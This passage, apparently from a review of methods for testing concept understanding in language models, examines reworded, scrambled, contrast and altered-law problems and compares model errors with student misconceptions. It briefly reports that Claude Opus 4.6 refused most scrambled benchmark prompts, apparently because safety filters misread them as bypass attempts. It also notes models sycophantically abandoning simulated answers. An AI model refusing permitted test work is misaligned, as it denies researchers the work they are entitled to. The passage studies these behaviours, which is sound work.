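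The small effect of rewording suggests that these models read problems well, but it is weaker evidence that they reason well. Golsefid's versions keep the original numbers and answers, and the original problems have been public for years, so a model could still repeat a memorised answer. Changing the numbers, as in GSM-Symbolic, rules that out. There is no equally simple remedy for concept questions like the trolley item, which has no numbers to change.

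Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes. They altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. For example, they reversed the word order, wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid, or mixed two problems together letter by letter. In nearly every case, they also told the model how to recover the original text.

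Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell much further for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (47 percent) and a 7-billion-parameter model from Nvidia (53 percent). The losses were largest when the change broke words into single letters. Tokens often contain several letters, so models have difficulty spelling out a scrambled text for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99 percent of the 2024 problems right when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns.

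Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52 percent, almost as much as the weakest model, but this was because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. A refusal doesn't show whether a model can do the mathematics, so a test should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

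These results show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can usually decode a problem written in an odd format and solve it. They don't show whether either model would recognise the same principle in a new setting, because the unscrambled text is the original problem. The researchers describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they did not test any people.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they got it alone, which is another reason to give each isomorphic item in its own conversation.

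Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are extending the GSM-Symbolic method to olympiad problems. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program that can compute the answers to new versions. The templates also restrict which numbers can be used. In one triangle problem, for example, the new side lengths must stay in the same order of size, and one must be more than twice another. The organisers of a contest on telling robust answers from fragile ones published examples in which a change had lowered a model's score. GPT-5.2's score fell from 100 to 60 percent on the triangle problem after rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60 to 30 percent on another problem after the organisers added typing errors.

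Those drops are much larger than the 3 and 8 percent averages, but each comes from a single problem that the organisers chose to show that drops occur. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs each. With ten runs, a difference at least as large as 6 right answers against 3 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. A difference at least as large as 10 against 6 would arise about 9 percent of the time, and a search through many problems and models is bound to turn up some cases like that. The examples may be genuine weaknesses, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are.

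### Same steps, different law

The newer benchmark *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses the word "isomorphic" differently. It contains 144 pairs of science problems in which the solution steps are supposed to stay the same while the subject and its laws change. One problem asks for the pressure of a gas from the ideal gas law, and its partner asks for the acidity of a solution from a chemistry formula. In both, the solver recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and calculates. A concept test instead needs to keep the law fixed and let everything else change.

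The researchers wanted to know why reasoning helps models with science problems. They compared five pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and a standard one. In two of the pairs, the versions were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. They recorded a *gain* when the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version missed. They argued that if reasoning improves the steps, gains should appear on both problems in a matched pair, because the steps are the same. A gain on only one would mean that reasoning had helped the model recall knowledge from that problem's field.

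In 63 of the 69 cases with at least one gain (91.3 percent), the gain was on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues concluded that reasoning mostly works as extended retrieval of knowledge. But gains were rare, so they would seldom occur on both problems in a pair even if knowledge had nothing to do with them.

There were 5 × 144 = 720 cases in all, with two problems in each. The 63 cases with one gain and the 6 with two make 75 gains on 1,440 problems, so the chance g of a gain on any one problem was

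g = 75 / 1,440 = 0.052

If a gain on one problem makes a gain on its partner neither more nor less likely, then

chance of a gain on exactly one = 2g(1 − g) = 0.0987

chance of a gain on both = g² = 0.0027

share of cases with only one gain = 0.0987 / (0.0987 + 0.0027) = 97 percent

| | Observed | Expected if gains are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on one problem only | 63 | about 71 |
| Gain on both problems | 6 | about 2 |
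| Share with only one gain | 91.3% | about 97% |

The calculation assumes that gains on the two problems are independent and that the chance of a gain is the same for every problem and every pair of models. The expected number of shared gains is still about two if that chance varies between pairs of models and between the first and second problems. But if some pairs of problems are more likely to show gains than others, for example because both problems are moderately difficult, shared gains would be more common than calculated, even without a common skill.

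So the 91.3 percent figure doesn't support the claim about knowledge. The models shared more gains than we would expect if their gains were independent, which is, if anything, evidence against the claim. That evidence is weak, because four of the six shared gains came from a single pair of models and differences in difficulty could explain them.

It isn't clear that switching reasoning on had much effect. Qwen3-32B gained 21 correct answers and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Many answers were also cut off when the model ran out of space, or were unusable. Excluding these raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37 to 54 percent. Some of the gains may therefore come from answers that happened to finish in one setting but not the other.

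The problems also have faults. In one published example, water flows at 18 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, and the problem asks for its speed where the pipe is 3 centimetres wide. The answer is 18 × (2/3)² = 8 metres per second, because the area depends on the square of the diameter. The partner problem, about gas passing through a membrane, gives the areas directly, so the solver can skip the squaring.

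In another example, the two problems are supposed to share no knowledge, but both ask for the probability that an average falls within certain limits and need the same theorem from statistics. The answer key lists 0.6247 for both. That is right for the original problem, but the correct answer to its partner is about 0.878, so a model that solved the partner correctly would be marked wrong and could appear to have improved on only one problem.

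A fairer test would include a change that should affect neither knowledge nor reasoning, such as reordering the options. If, in more than 90 percent of cases, that change also produced gains on only one problem, the pattern could be explained without reference to knowledge.

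## Same wording, different concept or different laws

Isomorphic items can't expose a model that answers "equal" whenever two bodies act on each other. *Contrast items* can, because they keep the familiar surface but change what decides the answer. For the trolleys, a few new words are enough:

> A heavy trolley rolls along a level track and hits a light trolley that is standing still. While the two are touching, how does the size of the heavy trolley's acceleration compare with the size of the light trolley's?

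The two forces are still equal, but that no longer settles the answer: the light trolley has the larger acceleration.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes this method for tests of language and images. Experts edit a test example slightly so that its right answer changes. An adversarial example, by contrast, is edited so that the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same. Even a good score on contrast items gives only an upper bound on how well a model tells such cases apart, since the experts won't think of every edit that could mislead it.

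### Several questions about one scene

A second template, "the light body is affected more", gives the right answer to the acceleration question. Catching both templates takes several questions about nearly the same scene:

| Compare... | Right answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| the forces the trolleys exert on each other | equal | Newton's third law |
| the sizes of their accelerations | larger for the light one | equal forces on unequal masses |
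| the sizes of their changes in momentum, ignoring friction | equal | equal forces for an equal time |
| the push on the light trolley and the friction on it, while the heavy trolley pushes it faster and faster | the push is larger | a body speeds up only if the forward force wins |

The last question is useful because it compares two forces, as the original item does, but its answer is not "equal". A model that always answers "equal" gets two of the four questions right. If the set counts as passed only when all four answers are right, that model scores zero, and a model that picks at random among "larger", "smaller" and "equal" passes once in 81 attempts on average.

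A contrast item may also be harder than the original. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) edits each mathematics problem in two ways. One edit keeps the solution method intact, and the other requires more difficult problem-solving. A model that fails only the second may be applying the familiar method, or it may be unable to carry out the new one. In under 10 percent of cases for each model, the model failed the original and the easier edit but solved the harder one, so human judgments of difficulty are not a safe guide to which versions a model can solve.

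A control question can help explain why a model answers "equal" for the trolleys. Suppose the same force acts on a 3 kg block and a 1 kg block in separate experiments, and the model has to say which block accelerates more. If it gets this right but the trolleys wrong, the familiar scene probably caused the error. If it gets both wrong, it may not have learned how acceleration depends on mass.

A model may also mistake the edit for a typing error. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on school-level problems with subtly altered conditions. Scores often fell by more than half, and by more than 60 percent for the best models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers considered whether the models had assumed the changes were typos and solved the problem the user probably meant. Adding an instruction called the "Forced Correct" prompt helped somewhat on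 the altered problems but generally lowered scores on the originals. A concept test can largely avoid this difficulty, because people are unlikely to type "acceleration" when they mean "force".

### When a sentence pattern becomes the clue

Textbook questions of the form "how does the force of X on Y compare with the force of Y on X" nearly always have the answer "equal". A model might therefore learn to respond to the sentence pattern alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built associations like this into training data to test whether models pick them up.

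They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, an earlier generation of the open Olmo family, on 21,606 examples built from pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentences were deliberately vague. In the country template, for example, Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France.

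The researchers then tested the models with five types of prompt. They presented each pair in its usual sentence pattern and in a pattern from another subject area, for example by putting Paris and France in the pattern used for genres. The examples in the table are simplified, and the figures are percentages of correct answers for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Prompt type | Example | Usual pattern | Other area's pattern |
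|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: the training wording | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
| Synonym: new words, same meaning and pattern | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonym: same pattern, altered meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Disfluent: same pattern, random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase: same meaning, new pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

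Across the three model sizes, scores for the first three types fell by 37 to 54 percentage points when the pattern came from another area. Larger models were no less affected. The fine-tuned models gave the expected answer to only 13 to 24 percent of the nonsense prompts in the usual pattern, so the leading example from Shaib and colleagues, the nonsense question about Paris that a model answered with "France", isn't typical.

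The experiment shows that models readily learn to use a sentence pattern as a clue. It is weaker evidence that the pattern overrides meaning, because the prompts were too vague to have much meaning. In one published case, the expected answer for the United Kingdom was London, but the model answered "England" when the prompt used the country pattern instead of the capital pattern. "England" is a reasonable answer to a question about a "fundamental association". The antonym prompts are also doubtful evidence, because to "lack a superficial detachment" from France is, if anything, to be attached to it. A model that answers "France" has therefore not clearly ignored the meaning.

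Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on two tasks from a public collection of training prompts. One asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, and the other asks whether one sentence follows from another. On the tweet task with synonym prompts, OLMo-2-7B scored 85 percent in the usual patterns and 48 percent in the others, GPT-4o scored 69 and 36 percent, and GPT-4o mini scored 100 and 44 percent. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent in both.

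These gaps are hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues could not see which patterns a model had learned for which subject, so they counted a pattern as usual for an input if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it did not. The exact prompts therefore had to score 100 percent in one group and zero in the other. Synonym prompts differ only slightly from the exact ones, so any model that is sensitive to wording will still show some gap, even if it doesn't link patterns to subjects. The groups also seem to have been very small, since GPT-4o mini's four scores on the tweets in the usual patterns are all multiples of one eighth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm what those models were trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

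The experiment with OLMo-2 is reason enough to design a concept test so that each sentence pattern appears in several questions with different right answers.

### Changing the rules of a task

Instead of changing the question, a tester can change the rules under which the model has to answer it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. They treated a task as a function f that gives an answer for an input x under a set of conditions w:

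answer = f(x, w)

Most tests keep the conditions (w) as usual and vary the input (x). Wu and colleagues changed the conditions and stated the new ones in the prompt. In base 10, for example, 57 + 26 = 83. In base 9, a 1 in the second column stands for nine, so 7 + 6 is one nine and four units, and the sum is 84. The carrying procedure is the same, so a model that has learned it in general should add correctly in both bases.

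GPT-4, working step by step, solved 98 percent of two-digit additions in base 10 and 39 percent in base 9. To check whether it understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90 percent of the time. Misunderstanding the instruction therefore can't explain most of the gap. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score in base 9 rose to 88 percent.

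Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum, since scores in the altered tasks were mostly lower but better than chance. They suspected, without testing anyone, that people would also do worse under time pressure but could manage with enough time. They acknowledged that base 9 may be slightly harder because its sums have more digits on average. The models are more than three years old, so the scores are dated, but later tests still use the design. According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), it requires a model to notice the changed premise and then reason consistently under it.

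### Three worlds with other laws

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, applied the idea to physics but did not tell the models the new laws. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work them out from 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. There were three worlds:

- In the F = mv world, force is proportional to velocity, not acceleration. A steady push produces a steady speed at once, and a body stops as soon as the push ends.
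- In the Aristotelian world, heavy bodies fall faster, smoke and flame rise by nature, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it.
- In Decay World, every directly measurable quantity of an isolated system, such as a pendulum's swing or a cup's temperature, loses 1 percent of its value per second.

Each trial had four stages. The model first proposed rules to explain the observations, then rewrote them with definitions and limits, then predicted what would happen in five new situations, and finally reviewed its own work. Every stage took place in a new conversation containing only the final text of earlier stages. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged each answer, and a human audit settled their disagreements.

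A trial passed only if the rules, the rewritten rules and every prediction passed. In the first two worlds, the set of rules also had to be well organised. Each model had five trials per world. The last two rows of the table use Zhang's published verdicts to count passes under fewer conditions.

| | F = mv | Aristotelian | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
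| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All models | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All models, ignoring organisation | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All models, predictions only | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the F = mv world, Claude and GPT-5.5 failed in different ways. Claude found the right rules in every trial, but in two trials it distorted or dropped one when rewriting them. GPT-5.5 passed on rules, rewriting and predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them on organisation because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Under Zhang's criteria, for example, a list of five or more rules fails if none of them refers to another. The prompt asked for the smallest possible set, so GPT-5.5 failed to follow instructions, though it got the physics right. In an earlier round without that request, it failed on organisation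 every time.

Gemini failed at the first stage in four of its five trials, and Zhang reports that it returned to F = ma. The predictions make this hard to accept for all four. If a body starts from rest under a steady push, doubling the time gives

F = mv: distance = vt, so twice as far

F = ma: distance = ½at², so four times as far

In three of the four trials, Gemini then made every prediction correctly for the F = mv world. It made them in a conversation that contained only its rewritten rules, so those rules must have described the new world fairly well. One forbidden word or stray claim was enough to fail the first stage. Gemini also failed on predictions in the fourth trial, so it may really have returned to Newton's laws in that one.

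### Right direction, wrong amount

No trial in Decay World passed, although 37 of the models' 60 numerical predictions were correct. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong amount. Each trial included four of these predictions. If each had an independent 62 percent chance of being correct, all four would be correct in only 0.62⁴, or about 15 percent, of trials. A strict passing rule can therefore produce a score close to zero even when the success rate on individual predictions is moderate.

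Zhang attributes the wrong amounts mostly to models assuming that energy is what decays. A pendulum released at 10 degrees should swing to

10 × 0.99³⁰ = 7.4 degrees

after 30 seconds. The energy of a small swing is proportional to the square of its angle, so if the energy lost 1 percent per second, the angle would still be 10 × 0.99¹⁵ = 8.6 degrees. The observations rule this out, because one of them reports a swinging weight whose amplitude falls from 10 to 3.7 centimetres in 100 seconds. A model that makes this mistake has used a familiar relation where the evidence contradicts it.

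The question about a marble orbiting a heavy sphere is less fair. The expected answer is that the radius shrinks from 1 metre to 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55 metres in a minute, but the observations describe such a radius only as shrinking slowly. They also describe moving bodies as slowing down by themselves. If the marble's motion loses 1 percent per second in this way and the sphere's pull is ordinary, the radius falls to 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.30 metres, because the radius of a nearly circular orbit is proportional to the square of the angular momentum. In ordinary gravity, a marble in a smaller orbit also moves faster, so its radius and its speed can't both lose 1 percent per second. Zhang intended the rest of mechanics to work as usual, so the world's rules for orbits are inconsistent. A quarter of the 60 predictions concerned the orbit, and errors in them are weak evidence about a model's ability to reason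 under new laws.

### What counted as a failure in the Aristotelian world

The Aristotelian observations are all true in our world. An iron ball dropped from a tower lands before a dried pea, because air slows the pea more, and a cart does stop. A model can explain these observations with Newton's laws without overlooking any evidence, but it fails because the prompt bans words such as "density", "friction" and "gravity" and because the judges look for Aristotle's distinctions.

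The ban covered related forms of a word and applied even when a model mentioned an idea only to reject it. Zhang's public repository *PhysLit* (2026) lists "forceful" among the concepts counted as banned in the first round. One of Claude's trials failed partly because Claude called some bodies "denser". In the same trial, Claude promised not to use the standard result that a feather falls like an iron ball, and the audit counted this as exposure of forbidden knowledge.

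In another trial, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air. The expected answer was that such a chamber can't exist, which was Aristotle's view. But none of the 12 observations mentions an empty space, so a model could reach this answer only from knowledge of the history of physics, which the test was meant to exclude.

Zhang had good reason to ban words such as "inertia", because a model that writes them may be repeating a textbook. But a model's word choice doesn't show which law it is using. Numerical predictions that differ between the two sets of laws are better evidence, and the F = mv world provides several such predictions.

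The judges also made errors. In the first audited round for each world, the human audit upheld the OpenAI judge's verdict in 14 of 17 disagreements about the Aristotelian answers, but the Claude judge's in 10 of 12 about F = mv and 12 of 18 about Decay World. In Decay World, 16 of the OpenAI judge's 18 disputed verdicts cited a banned word that either wasn't in the answer or wasn't on the list. The audit corrected such cases, but it covered only disagreements, so mistakes that both judges made remained.

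### Self-review, sample size and human performance

In the fourth stage, the models mostly failed to find their own errors. Among trials with at least one failure in the first three stages, the model reported no earlier error in 5 of 6 for F = mv, 7 of 9 for the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 for Decay World. Zhang sees this as a general weakness in self-review, but the set-up could have produced much of it. The reviewing conversation contained the model's three earlier answers, but the input Zhang describes does not include the observations. One review question was whether the answers used concepts that the observations did not imply, which a model can't properly check without seeing the observations. A fair test would supply them and measure how often a model reports errors in correct work.

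Zhang acknowledges that the samples are too small to rank the models. GPT-5.5 passed 4 of 5 Aristotelian trials and Claude 2 of 5, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. All 15 trials in a world also use the same observations and the same new situations, so testing whether models can reason under unfamiliar laws in general would take many more worlds.

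No people took the test, so nobody knows how many physicists would pass it. The first two worlds may favour people who have never studied physics. The law of the F = mv world is close to the common misconception that motion needs a force, so a student who holds that misconception could describe the world correctly, while a physicist would have to set aside years of training. The F = mv world is also not entirely new to language models, because their training text contains many discussions of this misconception.

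### Inferring a law and applying one

Zhang tested whether models can infer a law, a task closer to research than to a concept test. A student who takes the Force Concept Inventory has already heard Newton's laws and has to apply them. Someone may apply a law well but be poor at discovering one, so a failure in Zhang's first stage is not evidence of a missing concept. The predictions are closer to a concept test, but the models made them by applying rules they had written themselves, including any mistakes in those rules.

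*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can apply a changed law of physics described in the prompt. A judging model gives the answer 3 points if it applies the law correctly throughout, 2 if it uses the law but makes a significant error, 1 if it mostly falls back on real physics, and 0 if it misses the point or is a refusal. This scale distinguishes a calculation error from a return to familiar physics, which pass/fail grading does not, but the scores still depend on a single judging model.

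An item with a numerical answer needs no judge. The trolley collision could take place in a world where the force a body exerts in a collision is proportional to its own mass, and all other laws are the usual ones. The 3 kg trolley then exerts a force of 3k and the 1 kg trolley a force of k, so the accelerations are

light trolley: 3k / 1 = 3k

heavy trolley: k / 3

In this world, the light trolley's acceleration is nine times the heavy one's, compared with three times in ours. The light trolley accelerates more in both worlds, so asking for the ratio reveals which law the model used, but asking only which trolley accelerates more does not. A separate check, such as asking which trolley exerts the larger force in this world, shows whether the model has understood the new law. If it passes the check and then answers "three times", it has probably reverted to Newton's third law in the calculation.

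## Whether models choose the wrong answers that students choose

A wrong answer can reveal the rule behind it, as "three times" does in the altered trolley collision and as distractors do in a concept inventory. A student who chooses option A of the original trolley item, which says that the heavy trolley exerts the larger force, probably believes that the bigger or more active body exerts more force, because students explain such answers that way in interviews.

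Even students can choose the same wrong answer for different reasons. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to count these reasons for school word problems. They had a language model write 12 separate lines of reasoning towards each wrong answer, removed the implausible ones and merged those that made the same mistake. On average, 1.87 different mistakes remained per question. The figure is rough because language models wrote and judged the reasoning, and the wrong answers came from GPT-3.5 playing a student.

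Nobody has interviewed a model in the way that would tie option A to a belief, and a model may choose A for at least three reasons:

| Why a model might choose A | How the error should behave |
|---|---|
| It follows the same wrong rule as students: heavier bodies push harder. | It returns with skaters, ferries and sacks of flour. |
| It imitates text in which people express this belief about such scenes. | It weakens when the wording or setting is unfamiliar. |
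| Something unrelated is at work, such as a preference for the first option. | It changes when the options change places. |

The position of an answer can strongly influence which one a very small model chooses. In *ADAGE* (2026), a multilingual analogy test, a model with 270 million parameters chose option D 89.6 percent of the time. If D had been students' most common wrong answer, the model would have appeared to make the same mistake as students.

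### First comparisons with students

*ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* (Wheeler and Scherr, 2023) found that ChatGPT often stated a physical principle correctly and then misapplied it, making many of the same mistakes as students. A longer account, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* (Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt), reports that ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, averaged 51 percent on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). It scored 88 percent on questions about Newton's third law but only 23 percent on questions about describing motion. Like many students, it sometimes added velocities in different directions as if they were plain numbers.

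One of its errors has two possible explanations. A rocket drifts sideways at speed v₀, and then its engine fires with a constant thrust at right angles to the original path. If the thrust gives an acceleration a, the speed after a time t is

speed = √(v₀² + a²t²)

so the rocket goes faster and faster. ChatGPT answered that the speed stays constant. A student might say the same from a belief that a constant force produces a constant speed. ChatGPT's explanation was that the rocket moves in a circle, which would be correct for an orbit, where the force keeps turning with the motion. Wheeler and her co-authors suggest that it had mistaken the question for another common type. The answer "constant" would count as a student-like error, although the explanation points to template matching.

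In the same year, Kieser and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer the FCI as a tenth-grade student or as an engineering student. It averaged about 24 out of 30 in both roles and 25 with no role, far above the real engineering students they tested. When they told it to answer as a person with a particular misconception, its scores varied widely. As someone who thinks that the stronger body exerts the larger force, it got almost every question wrong, although only four of the 30 test Newton's third law. A student with that belief would have no reason to miss questions about falling balls. In the published examples, GPT-4 could name the option that a person with the misconception would choose and still give the right answer.

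### How often do the choices coincide?

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) measured how often a model's wrong answer is also the students' most common wrong answer, which none of the comparisons above did. It used 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, including 636 in physics, and at least 50 students had answered each one. It tested ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

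The researchers determined each model's choice in two ways. First, they gave the model the question with all its options and took the letter it assigned the highest probability. Second, they gave it only the question and took the option whose text had the highest probability as a continuation, averaged over the tokens. The table shows how often a model's wrong choice was also the students' most common wrong choice.

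| | Errors when choosing a letter | Commonest distractor, by letter | Commonest distractor, by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 1,781 | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1,887 | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |

A model that picked at random among the three distractors would choose the one most common among students 33.3 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues don't state this baseline, and without it "over half" sounds more impressive than it is. The smallest Qwen model chose that distractor 18 percentage points more often than chance, and the largest 26 points more often.

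Students don't always choose the commonest distractor either, so it also helps to know how a single student would do. The published results allow an estimate. For each error, the researchers divided the popularity of the chosen distractor by that of the commonest one. The smallest Qwen model averaged 0.648 on this score when they used the option texts. It chose the commonest distractor, which scores 1, in 39.0 percent of its errors, so the average score r of the other distractors must satisfy

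0.648 = 0.390 + 0.610 × r, which gives r = 0.42

If the second and third distractors are each about 0.42 times as popular as the first, the first attracts 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.42), or 54 percent, of students' wrong answers. When the models chose letters and got a question wrong, they picked the most popular distractor about as often as students did. The 54 percent estimate is rough because it depends on which questions this model missed and which distractors it chose.

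The text-based figures are only 5 to 10 points above chance. Liu and colleagues think choosing a letter gives better agreement because students also compare the options with one another. The gap may also be evidence against imitation. If the models picked the distractors students choose mainly because people often write such answers after such questions, the text of those distractors should be especially probable as a continuation, but it was only slightly so. This evidence is weak because the probability of a short phrase also depends on how common its words are.

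All these models date from 2024, and the largest Qwen model missed only 435 of the questions. There is less evidence on newer models, and it gives less support to the idea that models make the same errors as students. Tufino and colleagues found that on the relativity inventory items where GPT-5.2 did worst, its usual mistakes differed from those of students.

### Simulated students

If models made students' mistakes on request, test makers could try out new items on simulated classes before giving them to real students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten openly available models play students of different ability on 631 questions from the American national mathematics assessment. The share of simulated students who answered a question correctly predicted the real share well, with correlations of up to 0.82 when the researchers combined several models.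 Models that were weaker at mathematics generally predicted the real share better.

The simulated classes were much worse at predicting which mistake pupils make. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31 to 47 percent of questions. Guessing among the wrong answers would match on 25 percent of five-option questions and 33 percent of four-option questions, so the worst models may have done no better than guessing. Acquaye and colleagues give chance as 20 to 25 percent, but that counts the right answer as a possible choice. If 300 simulated pupils answered as real ones do, their most common mistake would match the real pupils' on nearly every question, so the best possible result is higher here than in the comparison of single choices.

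A simulated pupil also gives up its mistake too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer, and then sent one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only stated that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the right answer, their score is

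selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the three shares on one set of arithmetic problems were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73, which gives a score of 0.10. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.01. Training on suitable examples raised the score by as much as 0.56.

The comparison with misaligned feedback is a little unfair to the models, because the prompt gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Since one wrong answer can come from several mistakes, the prompt did not always contain enough information to show that the feedback was misaligned. But the Qwen model corrected itself in 92 percent of cases when told only that its answer was wrong, and a student with a real misconception would seldom do that. Ikram and colleagues saw the same tendency to correct mistakes when they gave models the beginning of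 a student's faulty solution and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's answer in 22 percent of cases and the right answer in 70 percent.

These results come from models simulating students, and a model's own mistakes may be more stable than the ones it makes in that role. Still, they show that the distractors that attract a simulated class do not reliably predict those that attract real students.

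### Misconceptions put in by training

Researchers can also train a misconception into a model and see how it behaves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, wrote a program that solves 16 types of linear equation, either correctly or with one of 20 documented errors. One error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket:

correct: 3(2x + 1) = 15, so 6x + 3 = 15 and x = 2

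error: 3(2x + 1) = 15, so 6x + 1 = 15 and x = 7/3

The researchers first trained three small models to solve at least 90 percent of the equations, then trained them further on examples of a single error. The models learned the error but also began to fail on equations where it could not arise, such as those without brackets, whereas a student who mishandles brackets usually has no trouble with x + 4 = 9. Adding correct examples, in some cases only a quarter as many as the faulty ones, largely restored the models' accuracy on the other equations, and they still made the error where it applied. When the researchers trained a model on ten errors together, its accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93 to 98 percent. They suggest that the variety helped it distinguish right steps from wrong ones.

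The models needed training examples that included the steps leading to the error. After training on wrong final answers alone, they reproduced the intended error in less than 30 percent of cases, even with 1,600 examples. If this holds for ordinary training text, a list of wrong answers would teach a model much less about a misconception than text that shows the reasoning behind it. However, fine-tuning a small model on artificial equations is very different from training on a vast mixture of mostly correct text, so a large model would not necessarily overapply a misconception in this way.

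The experiment does suggest a way to check whether a model is following a student's rule. A rule such as "heavier bodies push harder" gives wrong answers on some items and right answers on others, such as those where two trolleys have equal mass. A model that chooses A for unequal trolleys and also fails with equal ones is not following that rule, even if its first answer is the one students choose.

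### People match patterns too

Models sometimes make the same errors as people because both are matching templates. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with two possible endings. In one, soup stands on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right 71 percent of the time and tended to miss the same kinds of scene as the models. Across 22 combinations of topic and format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

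Details that should not matter had large effects. When coffee was on the table, 79 percent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew. The people who got the stew question wrong may have assumed that the stew was on the stove because the story mentioned both, which is a sensible way to read a story. People who saw a question again often repeated their mistake, so the errors were not just carelessness.

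Each question has two possible endings, so only one answer is wrong. The study can therefore show that people and models find the same questions hard, but not that they prefer the same distractor. To look for a common cause, the researchers examined attention heads, the components of a network that carry information from one word to another. They replaced a head's activity with its activity on a slightly changed scene and measured how much the model's answer shifted. Some heads responded mostly to changes in content, such as a painting in place of a mountain, and others to changes in the relation, such as south in place of north. Switching off the content heads reduced the model's resemblance to people more than switching off the others.

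Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The evidence for models comes from direct intervention, although switching off the content heads also lowered accuracy more, so general damage may explain part of the effect. The only evidence for people is their resemblance to the models. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 percent right and resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes. Distractors that tempt people will probably mislead such models less and less often.

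### Measuring how concentrated the wrong answers are

A class that agrees on one wrong answer probably shares an idea, while a class whose errors are evenly spread may be guessing. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, turn this into a number. They calculate the Shannon entropy H, which Tufino and colleagues applied to all answers, for the wrong answers alone, and convert it:

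effective number of distractors = 2^H

The effective number is 1 if every wrong answer is the same and 4 if four distractors are equally popular. In the trolley example, 38 of 100 students were wrong: 25 chose A, 6 chose D, 5 chose B and 2 chose E. That gives H = 1.43 and an effective number of 2.7. Dividing by the number of available distractors makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. With four distractors here, the result is 0.67.

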